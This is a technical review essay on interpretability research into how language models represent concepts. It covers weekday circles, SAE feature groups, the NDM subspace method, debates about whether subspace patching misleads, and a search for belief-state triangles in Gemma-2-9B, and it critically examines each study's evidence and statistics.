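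One piece of evidence is that the model combines the month and the number at layer 18, at the last token of the question, but a circle for the answer appears there only at layers 22 to 25. Feucht and colleagues also patched the intermediate result of a month question into an ordinary addition problem. The model then gave the predicted sum, such as 14, in over 60% of cases, counting answers that were exactly 100 too high, and never gave a month. A group of 28 neurons at layer 18 performs much of the computation for ordinary addition, and calendar questions use many of the same neurons. Switching off all 28 reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%.

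The two sets of interventions are compatible because changing the day on the circle changes an input to the sum, which will change the answer however the model adds. For Llama-3.1-8B, the plane's label should therefore be "which day this word names", not "calendar arithmetic". Feucht and colleagues studied only this model, so Mistral may use another method.

### Seven places or a continuous ring

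The plots in the 2024 study mostly showed a separate group of points for each of the seven days. To test whether the positions between these groups have meaning, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The early phrase lay slightly towards Sunday and the late one slightly towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle represents time continuously. Olah had proposed a similar test with "midnight on Tuesday".

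Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B but doubt that they represent time. In sentences that combined 22 clock times with all seven days, the time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", shifted it by a similar amount. The model did represent the time of day, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the circle.

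They also tested whether the small shifts affect the output, using prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". Moving the activation for "Wednesday" halfway to a neighbouring day changed the predicted time by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. A shift of the same size in the direction that separates early from late, excluding the part along the ring, changed it by one to two hours. The points between two days didn't seem to represent uncertainty either. With "sometimes on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday", the activation mostly stayed on one day's spoke and moved closer to the centre of the circle.

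Gupta and colleagues recorded activations on 32,799 excerpts of web text that ended in a weekday. The gaps between days looked full until they removed whatever the earlier text adds to all the days equally. Before that, the typical scatter of one day was 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. To remove the earlier text's effect, they replaced the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six, and subtracted the average of the seven activations from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 times the radius, and seven distinct clusters appeared.

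Researchers could use the same swap on other clusters of interchangeable words, such as months or countries. Without it, they might mistake variation in the surrounding text for variation in the concept.

When Gupta and colleagues steered an activation around the circle at layer 2, the model's output changed slowly near each weekday and quickly in between, which fits seven separate states. At layer 28, near the end of the model, the change was much smoother. Smooth steering at a late layer is therefore weak evidence that earlier layers use a continuous ring.

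The steps at layer 2 are not conclusive either. Gupta and colleagues found that the scores for weekday names in the output account for only part of the pattern. They also point out that weekdays have seven separate values, so a concept that varies continuously, such as colour, might give a different result.

### Features that are active together

A group of features in Gemma-2-2B may be a better example of a graded layout. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom, in a research project from 2024, grouped SAE features that tend to be active on the same tokens, whatever their directions. If A and B are the sets of tokens on which two features are active, the strength of the link between them is

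J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

For example, if all 100 tokens that activate one feature are among the 10,000 that activate another, the strength of their link is only 0.01. Features that are active almost everywhere therefore don't connect all the others. Clarke and colleagues then removed weak links until no group had more than 200 features.

One group of features was active on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One feature was active in every case, while others distinguished "one of", "some of" and "all of". "Many of" activated the features for both "some" and "all", with "some" stronger, while "almost all of" activated "all" more strongly. The relative strengths form a scale that is easy to miss when reading each feature separately. Ordinary phrases fall in the middle of this scale, unlike in the gaps between weekdays.

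But the scale may depend partly on the SAE. In an SAE with fewer active features per token at the same layer, a similar group separated the phrases more sharply. Groups also became smaller and less common in wider SAEs, which have more features in total. Clarke and colleagues found the original group by searching plots of small groups for cases they could interpret, so it isn't a random example.

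Similarity and co-occurrence can also miss related features. On a circle, features on opposite sides point in different directions, and features that each cover a short stretch may seldom be active together. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, argue that looking for similar directions may not be enough to find a curved structure, because SAEs often split one among many partly redundant features. They therefore look for features that are active together either unusually often or unusually rarely. A Monday feature and a Thursday feature could then be grouped together because they are so rarely active at the same time.

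## Subspaces learned without labels in GPT-2, Qwen and Gemma

A Monday feature and a Thursday feature are rarely active together because a token can name only one day. Many other properties also take only one value at a time, such as a token's position in its document or the token directly before it. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) introduces neighbor distance minimization (NDM), which uses this mutual exclusion to divide a model's whole activation space into subspaces, without labels or an SAE. Ideally, each subspace would hold one variable, such as the previous token, whatever value it takes.

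### Close neighbours in every subspace

The superposition hypothesis requires that few features be active at once, but Huang and Hahn argue that it matters more that the features are mutually exclusive. "The previous token is 'the'" and "the previous token is 'under'" can't both be true of the same token, so their directions can overlap with little interference. But every token has both a previous token and a topic, so it makes sense for the model to store those two variables in orthogonal subspaces.

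Suppose a three-dimensional space has three features in the horizontal plane, of which only one is active at a time, and two more on the vertical axis. The activations lie on three lines when projected onto the horizontal plane, but fill an area when projected onto a vertical plane, because any horizontal feature can combine with any height. Points on a line have much closer neighbours than points spread over an area. For 10,000 points scattered at random, the average distance to the nearest neighbour is 0.00005 on a line of length 1 and 0.005 in a square with sides of length 1. Splitting the space into the horizontal plane and the vertical axis therefore gives smaller nearest-neighbour distances than splitting it into a vertical plane and a horizontal axis.

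NDM looks for the split with the smallest distances. It multiplies every activation h by a matrix R, which rotates or reflects the space, and cuts the resulting list of coordinates into blocks, one for each subspace. Training adjusts R to minimise

(1/N) Σ_s Σ_n ‖ĥ_n^(s) − ĥ_n*^(s)‖, subject to RᵀR = I

where ĥ_n^(s) is the part of activation n in subspace s, and n* is the activation nearest to it in that subspace. An activation can have a different nearest neighbour in each subspace. One neighbour might share its previous token and another its topic.

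The method also has to find the size of each subspace. For GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions, Huang and Hahn started with 24 subspaces of 32 dimensions each. At intervals during training, they estimated the mutual information between every pair and divided it by the pair's total number of dimensions. They merged the pairs that scored above a threshold and continued training until no pair scored above it. This left between 11 and 13 subspaces, depending on the layer. No subspace can be smaller than the starting size, so a two-dimensional circle representing the weekdays would have to share its subspace with at least 30 other dimensions.

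Huang and Hahn first tested NDM on artificial activations with known feature groups. They trained a small network to compress 40 features, in two groups of 20, into 12 dimensions. At most one feature per group was active at a time. The network represented the two groups in orthogonal subspaces, and NDM, using only the activations, recovered two six-dimensional subspaces that separated the groups almost perfectly. With 160 or 400 features, NDM came close to separating the groups but sometimes got stuck with two of them mixed in one subspace. These tests show that NDM can find such groups when they exist, but not that language models have them.

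### Reading a subspace through its preimages

To find out what a subspace encodes, Huang and Hahn take one token's projection onto it and read its preimage, the inputs with similar projections. Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024), in *InversionView*, developed the idea for whole activations. If an activation encodes only that the subject of a sentence is John, then "John is on leave today" and "John has a cute dog" should produce the same activation. Different inputs seldom produce exactly the same one, so the definition allows a tolerance ε:

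B = {x : D(f(x), z) ≤ ε}

Here z is the activation to interpret, f(x) is the activation that input x produces at the same place in the model, and D is a measure of distance.

A preimage also shows what the model has discarded. Huang, Panwar and colleagues trained a small transformer to count how often a given letter occurred in a string. In one example, the model had to count "g", which occurred three times. Partway through the first layer, the preimage contained only strings that asked about "g", but some had four. After that layer's feed-forward network, only strings with three were left. In the next layer, at the token where the model gives its answer, the strings still had a count of three but the letter could be "c" or "m", so the model had kept the count and mostly dropped the letter.

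Huang, Panwar and colleagues adjusted the tolerance ε until they could see coherent concepts, so the coherence of a preimage is partly a result of that choice.

For GPT-2's subspaces, Huang and Hahn recorded about 1.18 million activations per layer, from 2,000 excerpts of MiniPile, a small sample of the Pile, and 2,000 artificial prompts. They usually counted an input as part of the preimage if the cosine similarity between the two projections was above 0.85. After layer 4, counting from 0, NDM had found 11 subspaces. Four of them gave different readings for the same token, the "a" in "under a different licence":

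| Subspace | Dimensions | What the inputs in the preimage share | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 96 | The marked token is "a" | Current token |
| 6 | 64 | The token before it is "under" | Previous token |
| 7 | 32 | It is at about position 118 | Position |
| 8 | 32 | The text is about licences or permission | Topic |

The readings mostly held for other tokens. At "different", subspace 6 gave the previous token, "a", and at "licence" it gave "different". Subspace 7 gave roughly the right position for tokens near positions 384 and 565. One label can therefore describe a whole subspace, whereas an SAE might need a separate feature for every possible previous token.

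Huang and Hahn don't report preimages from randomly rotated subspaces or from an untrained model. Both would be useful baselines, especially for subspaces 2 and 7. GPT-2 adds a token embedding to a position embedding before the first layer, so an untrained copy would also contain information about the token and its position. Information about the previous token and the topic is more interesting because it must come from attention, though even untrained attention mixes in some information from earlier tokens.

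### Subspaces without a stable label

Four of the other seven subspaces after layer 4 encode the few most recent tokens in slightly different ways. One of them, subspace 0, seems to encode some phrases as units. Its preimages shared the current token at "for" and "a", but at "while" they shared the whole phrase "for a while".

What subspace 4 encodes depends on the current token. If that token is fairly rare and has already occurred in the text, the preimage contains other tokens that have also occurred before, whatever they are. Otherwise, it contains copies of the current token. Someone who read only a few preimages could label the subspace "current token" and miss the other case. Huang and Hahn suggest that the subspace might hold the current token by default until a repetition overwrites it, or that NDM failed to separate two variables.

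Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation of subspaces 9 and 10. In subspace 9, nearly all projections point in almost the same direction, so almost any input could appear in the preimage. The projections are usually short in the middle of a word that spans several tokens, and very long at the token that marks the end of a text. A large average activation could produce this pattern, and they don't mention subtracting the mean before comparing directions. Subtracting it, as in the k-means run on Qwen, might make the differences between inputs easier to see.

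A subspace without a readable preimage can still affect the model's computation. Another subspace, after layer 8, has the same pattern of nearly identical directions, and a researcher who discarded every subspace that failed the reading test would have discarded it. Yet replacing its contents had the largest effect of any subspace in one of the tests below.

The interpretations of later layers are less complete. After layer 9, Huang and Hahn found no clear interpretation for four of the 13 subspaces. They also lowered the similarity threshold from 0.85 to 0.7 for some examples because too few inputs passed. Collecting more activations would be better, since a lower threshold also admits inputs that have less in common.

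### Patching subspaces in GPT-2

Huang and Hahn tested whether the model uses the subspaces by patching them one at a time from another prompt. They rotated both activations with R, exchanged one block of coordinates, and rotated the result back with Rᵀ before the model continued.

They did this in two tasks for which other researchers had already traced how GPT-2 Small reaches its answer. In the first, from Kevin Wang and colleagues (2022), the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Swapping the two names in the first clause changes their positions but not the right answer. In the second, from Hanna and colleagues (2023), the model has to complete a prompt such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. Huang and Hahn replaced 32 with 01 in the second prompt. In each of their five tests, they patched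 at a point where the relevant information had arrived but later layers had not yet used it.

If NDM works, one subspace should have most of the effect. In the test with years, patching subspace 4 reduced the total probability of valid answers by 30 percentage points. The next largest reduction was 5 points, and none of the other eleven subspaces reached 2. To summarise such results, Huang and Hahn used the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

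G = Σ_i Σ_j |Δ_i − Δ_j| / (2S Σ_i Δ_i)

where Δ_i is the effect of patching subspace i and S is the number of subspaces. If all subspaces have the same effect, the score is 0. If only one of four has any effect, the score is 6/8, or 0.75, and the maximum approaches 1 as the number of subspaces grows. The years test scored 0.72, and Huang and Hahn consider anything above 0.6 satisfactory.

A large subspace can have a large effect simply because it contains a lot of information. Two other versions of the score adjust for this, one by dividing each effect by the subspace's number of dimensions and the other by dividing it by the subspace's variance. Averaged over all five tests and all three versions, the score was 0.71 for NDM, 0.56 for subspaces made from clusters of similar SAE features, 0.38 for the better of two ways to group principal components, and 0.21 for random rotations.

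The average hides a large difference between the three versions. Each cell gives the score for NDM first and for the clustered SAE features second:

| Information changed | Effect alone | Effect per dimension | Effect per unit of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token, layer 4 | 0.89 / 0.60 | 0.89 / 0.44 | 0.90 / 0.60 |
| Position of the repeated name, layer 6 | 0.71 / 0.61 | 0.72 / 0.41 | 0.83 / 0.67 |
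| Position of the repeated name, layer 8 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.70 / 0.39 | 0.38 / 0.54 |
| The repeated name itself, layer 8 | 0.50 / 0.74 | 0.55 / 0.31 | 0.79 / 0.54 |
| Starting year, layer 9 | 0.72 / 0.71 | 0.67 / 0.56 | 0.78 / 0.61 |
| Average | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.71 / 0.42 | 0.74 / 0.59 |

The two methods are nearly tied on the effect alone, and the clustered features did clearly better in both layer 8 tests. NDM leads because of the other two columns, since it concentrates information in smaller subspaces with less variance. Smaller subspaces are useful for labelling because they have less room for unrelated information. NDM's one very low score, 0.38, probably reflects the subspace whose vectors have nearly identical directions but vary so much in length that dividing by the variance hides the effect.

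The 0.71 is also somewhat inflated, because Huang and Hahn tried 24 combinations of settings, with averages from 0.52 to 0.71, and chose the best one on these same five tests. So although NDM learns its subspaces without labels, they used known answers to choose the settings. They did the same for the clustered features, which makes the comparison fairer but doesn't show how either method would do on new tests. With the same settings, the average fell to 0.61 when they trained NDM on OpenWebText, which resembles GPT-2's own training data.

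A high score shows that one subspace holds most of the information about a variable, but the subspace may also hold other information, so the score is more like recall than precision.

### Memory against context in Qwen and Gemma

Huang and Hahn then applied NDM to one middle layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B and one of Gemma-2-2B. Because nobody had traced these models' computations in similar detail, the researchers used prompts in which two sources of information disagree. One prompt includes the claim that Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model must later complete "Max Planck won the Nobel Prize in". The model can copy "Literature" from the context or recall "Physics" from its training. Without patching, Qwen gave the answer from the context about 60% of the time.

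They prepared two altered versions of each prompt. One replaces both mentions of Planck with an invented name, which removes the memory but leaves something to copy. The other replaces only the first mention, which leaves the memory but breaks the link to the false statement. They then patched each subspace from each version at every token position.

In Qwen, patching subspace 2 from the version with two invented names made the model choose "Literature" every time. Patching the same subspace from the other version left the rate of remembered answers unchanged. Subspace 10 had the opposite pattern and affected only copying from the context. Some of Gemma's subspaces also mainly affected either recall or copying. With random rotations, principal components or the original coordinates, a subspace that had a large effect on one tended to have a large effect on the other.

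In the preimages, Qwen's subspace 2 grouped a partial name with tokens from other first names. Once the name was complete enough to identify a particular economist, the subspace grouped that person with other economists. Subspace 6, which also affected remembered answers, seemed from its preimages to hold the field of work of the last person the model had identified, even at later words such as "Prize". Huang and Hahn suggest that the model retrieves a fact into something like subspace 2, and that attention then copies it to other tokens.

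However, the patching results don't show that subspace 2 contains the laureate's field. An invented name differs from Planck's in several ways, including whether the model recognises it, so a subspace that encoded only recognition could give the same result. One could instead patch subspace 2 from a prompt about another real laureate, such as the economist Milton Friedman. If the answer changed to "Economics", that would be good evidence that the subspace carries the field. Huang and Hahn acknowledge that the subspace might carry other information that supports retrieval. They chose the settings with the best results for each model, so a test on new prompts would make the separation more convincing.

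### Patches that create an effect

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how patching a subspace can change a model's output even if the model never uses that subspace.

Suppose that, in a two-dimensional subspace, the activation is (1, 0) for prompt A and (−1, 0) for prompt B. The first coordinate distinguishes the prompts but has no effect on later layers. The second coordinate would affect later layers if it changed, but it is 0 on all ordinary text. The model therefore doesn't use this plane to distinguish A from B.

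Now patch from A into B along the diagonal v = (0.71, 0.71). A scores 0.71 on this direction and B scores −0.71. Raising B's score to match A's adds 1.41·v = (1, 1), and the patched activation is

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1).

The second coordinate is now 1, so the output can change. The diagonal patch takes a difference from a coordinate that later layers ignore and writes part of it into one that they read. Patching the first coordinate alone or the whole plane gives (1, 0), and patching the second coordinate alone leaves B unchanged, so none of these patches affects the output. Someone who saw only the diagonal patch's result might wrongly conclude that v encodes the difference between A and B.

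Makelov and colleagues found this effect in the Mary and John task. They used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction so that patching along it changes the output in a chosen way. They trained one direction inside the feed-forward network of layer 8 and another in the residual stream after that layer. Inside the feed-forward network, GPT-2 Small has 3,072 coordinates but passes them on through a matrix with only 768 outputs. At least 2,304 dimensions therefore have no influence on anything later. The table shows how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name, where 100% means that no preference is left:

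| What the patch replaced | Feed-forward network | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

For the residual stream, "ignored" means ignored by the three attention heads that do most of the copying of the name. In the feed-forward network, removing the ignored part of the direction removed most of its effect, and replacing the whole activation slightly helped the model give the right answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the network's weights with random numbers. The direction in the residual stream passed the same checks, so they recommend patching there and confirming the result by other means.

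Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a direction that faithfully represents a concept can have an ignored part too. They illustrate this with a toy network used by Makelov and colleagues, which turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and then computes the output 2·0 + 1·x = x. The third coordinate carries the signal. But when Wu and colleagues remove the ignored part of that coordinate's direction, (0, 0.4, 0.2) remains, and patching along it from x = 5 into x = 1 changes the output only to 1.8 instead of 5, which makes the right direction look like an illusion.

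That result depends on the length of what remains. The usual patching formula requires a direction of length 1, but (0, 0.4, 0.2) has a length of 0.45. Rescaling it to length 1 makes the output 5, so the direction passes. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the apparent illusion larger, but the arithmetic gives the opposite. However, the misleading diagonal between the first two coordinates also passes the rescaled test. The toy network has only one output, so removing the part of each direction that the output ignores leaves the same line for both. The example therefore can't show whether the test works in a real model.

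Wu and colleagues also object to the experiments. The 46.7% patch changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find anything. The measure can mislead, because a fall in the right answer's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as about 50%. But GPT-2's typical odds on this task are 33 to 1 in favor of the right answer, and a 46.7% reduction in the log odds brings them to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that this is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer.

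Wu and colleagues also make what seems a fair criticism of a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction to change one fact into another, such as the location of the Eiffel Tower from Paris to Rome. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on a single pair of facts, so it could succeed just by producing the second answer.

The two groups agree about much of the evidence. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, they also found that the residual stream after layer 8 held the position information and that the feed-forward network held almost none of it. They disagree about how to describe the direction in the feed-forward network. It could contain two real signals that normally cancel out, or the patch could have created the effect. Makelov and colleagues concede that the first is possible but find it unlikely, partly because such directions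 appear even with random weights.

Huang and Hahn give three reasons the problem should matter less for NDM: they patched the residual stream, they read the subspaces' preimages as a separate check, and NDM looks for independent subspaces instead of large effects. The two-dimensional example shows why independence helps. Along v and the other diagonal, (0.71, −0.71), prompt A has coordinates (0.71, 0.71) and B has (−0.71, −0.71). Each coordinate determines the other, so if the two prompts are equally common, the mutual information is 1 bit. On the original axes it is zero, because the second coordinate never changes, so NDM would reject the diagonal split.

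This is a good argument, but real subspaces are only approximately independent, and Huang and Hahn did use patching effects to choose their settings. The residual stream isn't completely safe either. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that trained subspace patches can create effects that the network doesn't produce itself, even in unmodified models on natural tasks. Most of these effects run through attention. It also notes that the residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues considered faithful had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation (140.7% against 123.6%).

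A subspace patch should therefore be compared with a patch of the whole activation at the same place. If the subspace patch has the larger effect, it may have created some of that effect, although another part of the activation could also be counteracting the subspace. In Qwen, patching subspace 2 and patching the whole activation both gave "Literature" every time. Since neither rate could exceed 100%, they don't show whether one patch had a larger effect. Comparing changes in the odds would avoid that limit.

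Another check is to look for ordinary activations near the patched one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move activations away from those the model normally produces. This shift is sometimes harmless, but sometimes it activates hidden pathways. Measuring only the patched activation's length can miss the shift. In the two-dimensional example, (0, 1) is as long as the activations for A and B, but a search through recorded activations would find nothing close to it.

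## Thirteen candidate clusters in Gemma-2-9B tested against null clusters

In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) looked for triangles, or their higher-dimensional equivalents, in the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B and selected 13 groups of SAE features as candidates. Unlike Huang and Hahn, who report no preimages from random subspaces for comparison, Levinson also put random groups of features through the same tests. Eight of the 13 candidates failed the main test, and only one of the other five also had some support from steering.

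### Uncertainty as a position in a triangle

Much of the information that helps to predict a text isn't stated in any one word. For example, a good predictor has to infer whether a passage is a news report, a personal story or a set of instructions. Researchers call these possibilities hidden states. A belief state is the list of their probabilities given the text so far. The term doesn't imply that the model has beliefs in the ordinary sense.

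Suppose the three probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. They must add up to 1, so the possible belief states fill a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one state, and the centre for complete uncertainty. Four states would fill a tetrahedron, and the general name for these shapes is a simplex. The hypothesis is that the model has a point in activation space for each state, v₁, v₂ and v₃, and that part of its activation lies at

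0.5v₁ + 0.3v₂ + 0.2v₃

If the corners are at (0, 0), (4, 0) and (0, 4), this point is (1.2, 0.8). The three weights are its barycentric coordinates.

Now suppose the next word is "I", which has a probability of 6% in a personal story and 1% in the other two kinds of text. Multiplying each belief by the matching probability gives 0.005, 0.018 and 0.002. Dividing by their sum gives the new belief state, (0.2, 0.72, 0.08), and the point moves to (2.88, 0.32), close to the corner for personal stories. If the hidden state can also change during the text, the rule becomes

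η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)**1**)

where η is the row of probabilities and **1** is a column of ones. The entry of T^(x) in row i and column j is the probability that a process in state i produces the token x and moves to state j.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested the idea on small transformers trained on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move between hidden states and produce a token at each step. For one process with three states, the theory predicts that the belief states form a fractal inside the triangle. A linear regression found the same fractal in a plane of the 64-dimensional residual stream. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the method doesn't produce the fractal from arbitrary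 data.

Ordinary language models can also represent belief states. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026), Balcells, Lee and colleagues gave six open models sequences of 20,000 letters from 40 hidden Markov models. At the best layer, a regression on the activations explained between 83% and 99% of the variation in the belief states. Moving an activation to the position of another belief state shifted the model's predictions towards the ones that belief implied, while moving it to a random position did not.

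In both studies, the researchers knew the hidden states and could calculate the right belief at every token. Levinson looked for triangles in activations on web text, where nobody knows what the hidden states are.

### From 16,384 features to 13 candidates

The search started from a published SAE for the residual stream at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. Levinson grouped its 16,384 feature directions with k-subspace clustering, which repeats the same two steps as k-means but gives each group a subspace instead of a centroid. The aim is to make

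Σᵢ ‖dᵢ − U_c(i) U_c(i)ᵀ dᵢ‖²

small, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and U_c(i) is an orthonormal basis for its group's subspace. This method can group features spaced around a circle, such as those for the weekdays, even if a threshold on similarity would not, because they all lie in one plane.

Levinson ran the clustering twice, with 512 and with 768 groups, which averaged 32 and 21 features per group. For each candidate group, Levinson then ran the model on web text from FineWeb and kept only the part of each activation that the group's features contributed. A small network called AANet fitted a simplex to these points, finding a few extreme points as its corners and describing every other point as a mixture of them. AANet's encoder and decoder can bend the space, so the fitted simplex doesn't have to be flat in the original activations.

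AANet returns corners and coordinates for any data, just as k-means always returns k groups. Levinson therefore fitted two to seven corners and looked for an "elbow", the number of corners after which adding more reduces the error much less. The final selection had 11 clusters with three corners and two with four, each with 4 to 26 features.

To name the corners, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled texts near each one in 20 independent rounds, and Levinson combined the results. The proposed concepts included text register, syntactic complexity and grammatical person. Only one cluster, whose corners seemed to hold instructions, promotional text and metadata, got a high confidence rating, and it later failed the predictive test.

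### A toy model with known states

Levinson first tried the procedure on a small transformer trained on five hidden processes at once. Each token combined one output from every process, so the vocabulary had 432 tokens. The transformer predicted the next token correctly 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.2% for random guessing.

The clustering found a separate group of features for each process. The groups explained 31% to 89% of the variation in the corresponding belief states, averaging 61%. For the three processes with triangular belief states, the elbow correctly appeared at three corners.

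This is a good sign for the clustering, but Levinson reports the best combination of settings. Someone searching web text has no known belief states to choose settings by. The result also doesn't show how often a real simplex would pass the later predictive test or a false one would fail it. Running that test on the toy model would have given estimates of both rates.

The belief states of the other two processes fill round shapes with no corners. Simplex, a research organisation that supported Levinson's work, explains in a post on its research that the triangle comes from assuming a fixed list of mutually exclusive states, but some processes have a more compact description in which the states of certainty form a continuum. A search for corners could miss such a shape in a language model, or fit a triangle to it.

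### Features that imitate a triangle

A group of features can look like a simplex without representing any mixture. Suppose one feature is active only on recipes, another only on tax forms and a third only on football reports. The activations then lie along three separate lines, and AANet can put a corner at the end of each. The resulting triangle isn't evidence that the model represents uncertainty, because no text falls between the corners. Levinson calls this a tiling artefact because the features only cover different parts of a region.

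The predictive test compares the triangle's coordinates with the best single feature. Levinson chose the 50 tokens whose predicted log-probability varied most between samples. For each token, one linear model predicted the log-probability from the barycentric coordinates, and a separate linear model for each feature in the group predicted it from that feature alone. The coordinates count as better for that token if they explain more of the variation in held-out samples than the best feature does. The reasoning is that if the group is only a set of tiles, a single feature should already contain all the predictive information.

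The test used two sets of samples, one near the corners of the simplex and one from its interior. The interior samples are more informative because a specialised feature can do well alone near a corner. The table shows the three null clusters and the five clusters that passed on at least one set, with passes in bold. Each cluster's name starts with the number of groups in its clustering run.

| Cluster | Features | Proposed concept | Tokens won near corners | Tokens won in interior | Steering score |
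|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512_181 | 26 | Syntactic role | **100%** | **100%** | not tested |
| 512_229 | 22 | Syntactic complexity | **100%** | **58%** | not tested |
| 512_471 | 10 | Grammatical person and complexity | 0% | **84%** | not tested |
| 512_504 | 22 | Syntactic role | 0% | **100%** | not tested |
| 768_596 | 6 | Grammatical person | **98%** | 16% | 0.419 |
| Null 512_138 | 51 | none | 0% | 0% | 0.358 |
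| Null 512_345 | 47 | none | 6% | 0% | 0.150 |
| Null 768_310 | 17 | none | 22% | 0% | 0.272 |

A caption in the paper mentions a null cluster that passed in the interior, but the results below it and the main text show no such cluster.

The coordinates had moderate advantages over the best feature. For cluster 512_181, they explained 61% of the variation near the corners, compared with 54% for the best feature. In the interior, they explained 24%, compared with 16%.

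Levinson concludes that the test rules out tiling for the five clusters that passed. That seems too strong, because a triangle's coordinates contain two independent numbers and a single feature contains only one, so the coordinates can predict better even when the features are pure tiles. In the earlier example, suppose a token has a log-probability of −2 in recipes, −4 in tax forms and −6 in football reports. The coordinates identify the kind of text, so they predict the log-probability perfectly. The best single feature can only separate one kind from the other two, which explains 75% of the variation if all three are equally common.

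The extra number doesn't guarantee that the coordinates will do better, since eight real clusters and all three null clusters failed the test. But a fairer comparison would be with a model that uses two or three of the group's features together. If the coordinates still did better, especially in the interior, that would be much stronger evidence of a mixture.

The scoring could also count against a real simplex. If the coordinates are probabilities of hidden states, the next token's probability is a weighted average of its values at the corners, but its log-probability is not. For example, if a token has a probability of 10% at one corner and 0.1% at another, its probability halfway between them is about 5%, but linear interpolation of the log-probabilities gives 1%. Predicting probabilities instead of log-probabilities would avoid this error, which is largest between the corners.

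Finally, coordinates that predict the next token may encode only that prediction. Shai and colleagues separated belief states from next-token predictions by using a process in which several belief states lead to the same next-token probabilities. Distances between activations matched distances between belief states closely (R² = 0.95) and distances between next-token predictions poorly (R² = 0.31). A test on web text would need similar cases, in which two hidden states predict the same next word but different words later on.

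### Three null clusters

Levinson made the null clusters by randomly dividing the same SAE features into groups with the same range of sizes as the real clusters. Only three of these groups passed the geometric screening that had produced the 13 candidates. Levinson then ran the later tests on all three.

Without the null clusters, the results of two of those tests would have looked far more convincing. One test measured whether the model's next-token predictions differed more between corners than within a corner. They did in all 13 real clusters, with ratios from 1.02 to 1.99, but also in all three null clusters, with ratios from 1.11 to 1.33. In the steering test, all eight real clusters that Levinson steered had positive scores, but the best null cluster scored higher than seven of them.

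The predictive test did separate the groups, with five passes out of 13 against none out of three. Yet if real and null clusters were equally likely to pass, and five of the 16 did, all five would be real ones about 29% of the time:

C(13, 5) / C(16, 5) = 1,287 / 4,368 = 0.29

Nine null clusters, all failing, would have brought this figure just below 5%. Levinson could have repeated the random division until there were enough.

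The very small p-values for individual clusters don't solve this problem. They show that the coordinates' advantage is consistent within one sample, but not that random groups of features would rarely have it. When the coordinates do better on all 50 tokens, the p-value is 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵, the smallest the test can give. That calculation treats the 50 tokens as independent, but all 50 comparisons use the same texts and the same coordinates.

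The null clusters also match the candidates imperfectly. The random groups had the right sizes overall, but two of the three that survived the screening contained 47 and 51 features, about twice as many as the largest candidate. The best of 51 features is harder to beat than the best of six, and three corners must cover more material. Comparing each candidate with several null clusters of its own size would be better.

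The screening result, 13 real groups against three random ones, is unlikely to be due to chance alone. But k-subspace clustering selects directions that fit into a small subspace, so its groups should have simpler shapes than random ones even if they encode no concept. A stricter null would use features that also share a small subspace but come from an untrained copy of the model.

### The one cluster that passed both tests

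Cluster 768_596 is the only candidate supported by both prediction and steering. The proposed concept is grammatical person, with third-person text at one corner, first-person text at another, and second-person text and instructions at the third. Levinson rates confidence in these labels as medium, and the descriptions from the labelling rounds were mixed for all three corners.

The second-person corner is especially doubtful. Of the samples near any corner, 78% were near this one, but a judge model, Qwen-2.5-72B, matched only 7% of the held-out texts near it to its description. Levinson calls it a phantom corner and thinks it may represent a common default state. Without it, only a contrast between first and third person remains, which a line is enough to represent.

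The predictive result doesn't clearly support a mixture either. Near the corners, the coordinates explained 27% of the variation and the best feature 22%. In the interior, the coordinates did no better than always guessing the average, while the best feature explained 9%. At each corner, a single feature also supplies between 97% and 100% of the group's activation. This looks much like the recipes and tax forms, with three separate detectors and no mixture between them.

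Neuronpedia's automatic labels for those three features suggest that the corners may reflect topic instead of grammatical person. The labels describe programming terms at the third-person corner, charities and donations at the first-person corner, and conversational phrases at the second-person corner. Automatic labels are often wrong, but these topics alone could produce the proposed pattern, since technical text is often impersonal, charities write about "our work", and conversation is full of "you". Texts that pair these topics with a different grammatical person could distinguish the two explanations. If the concept is grammatical person, a programmer's diary should lie near the first-person corner and a newspaper report about a charity near the third-person one.

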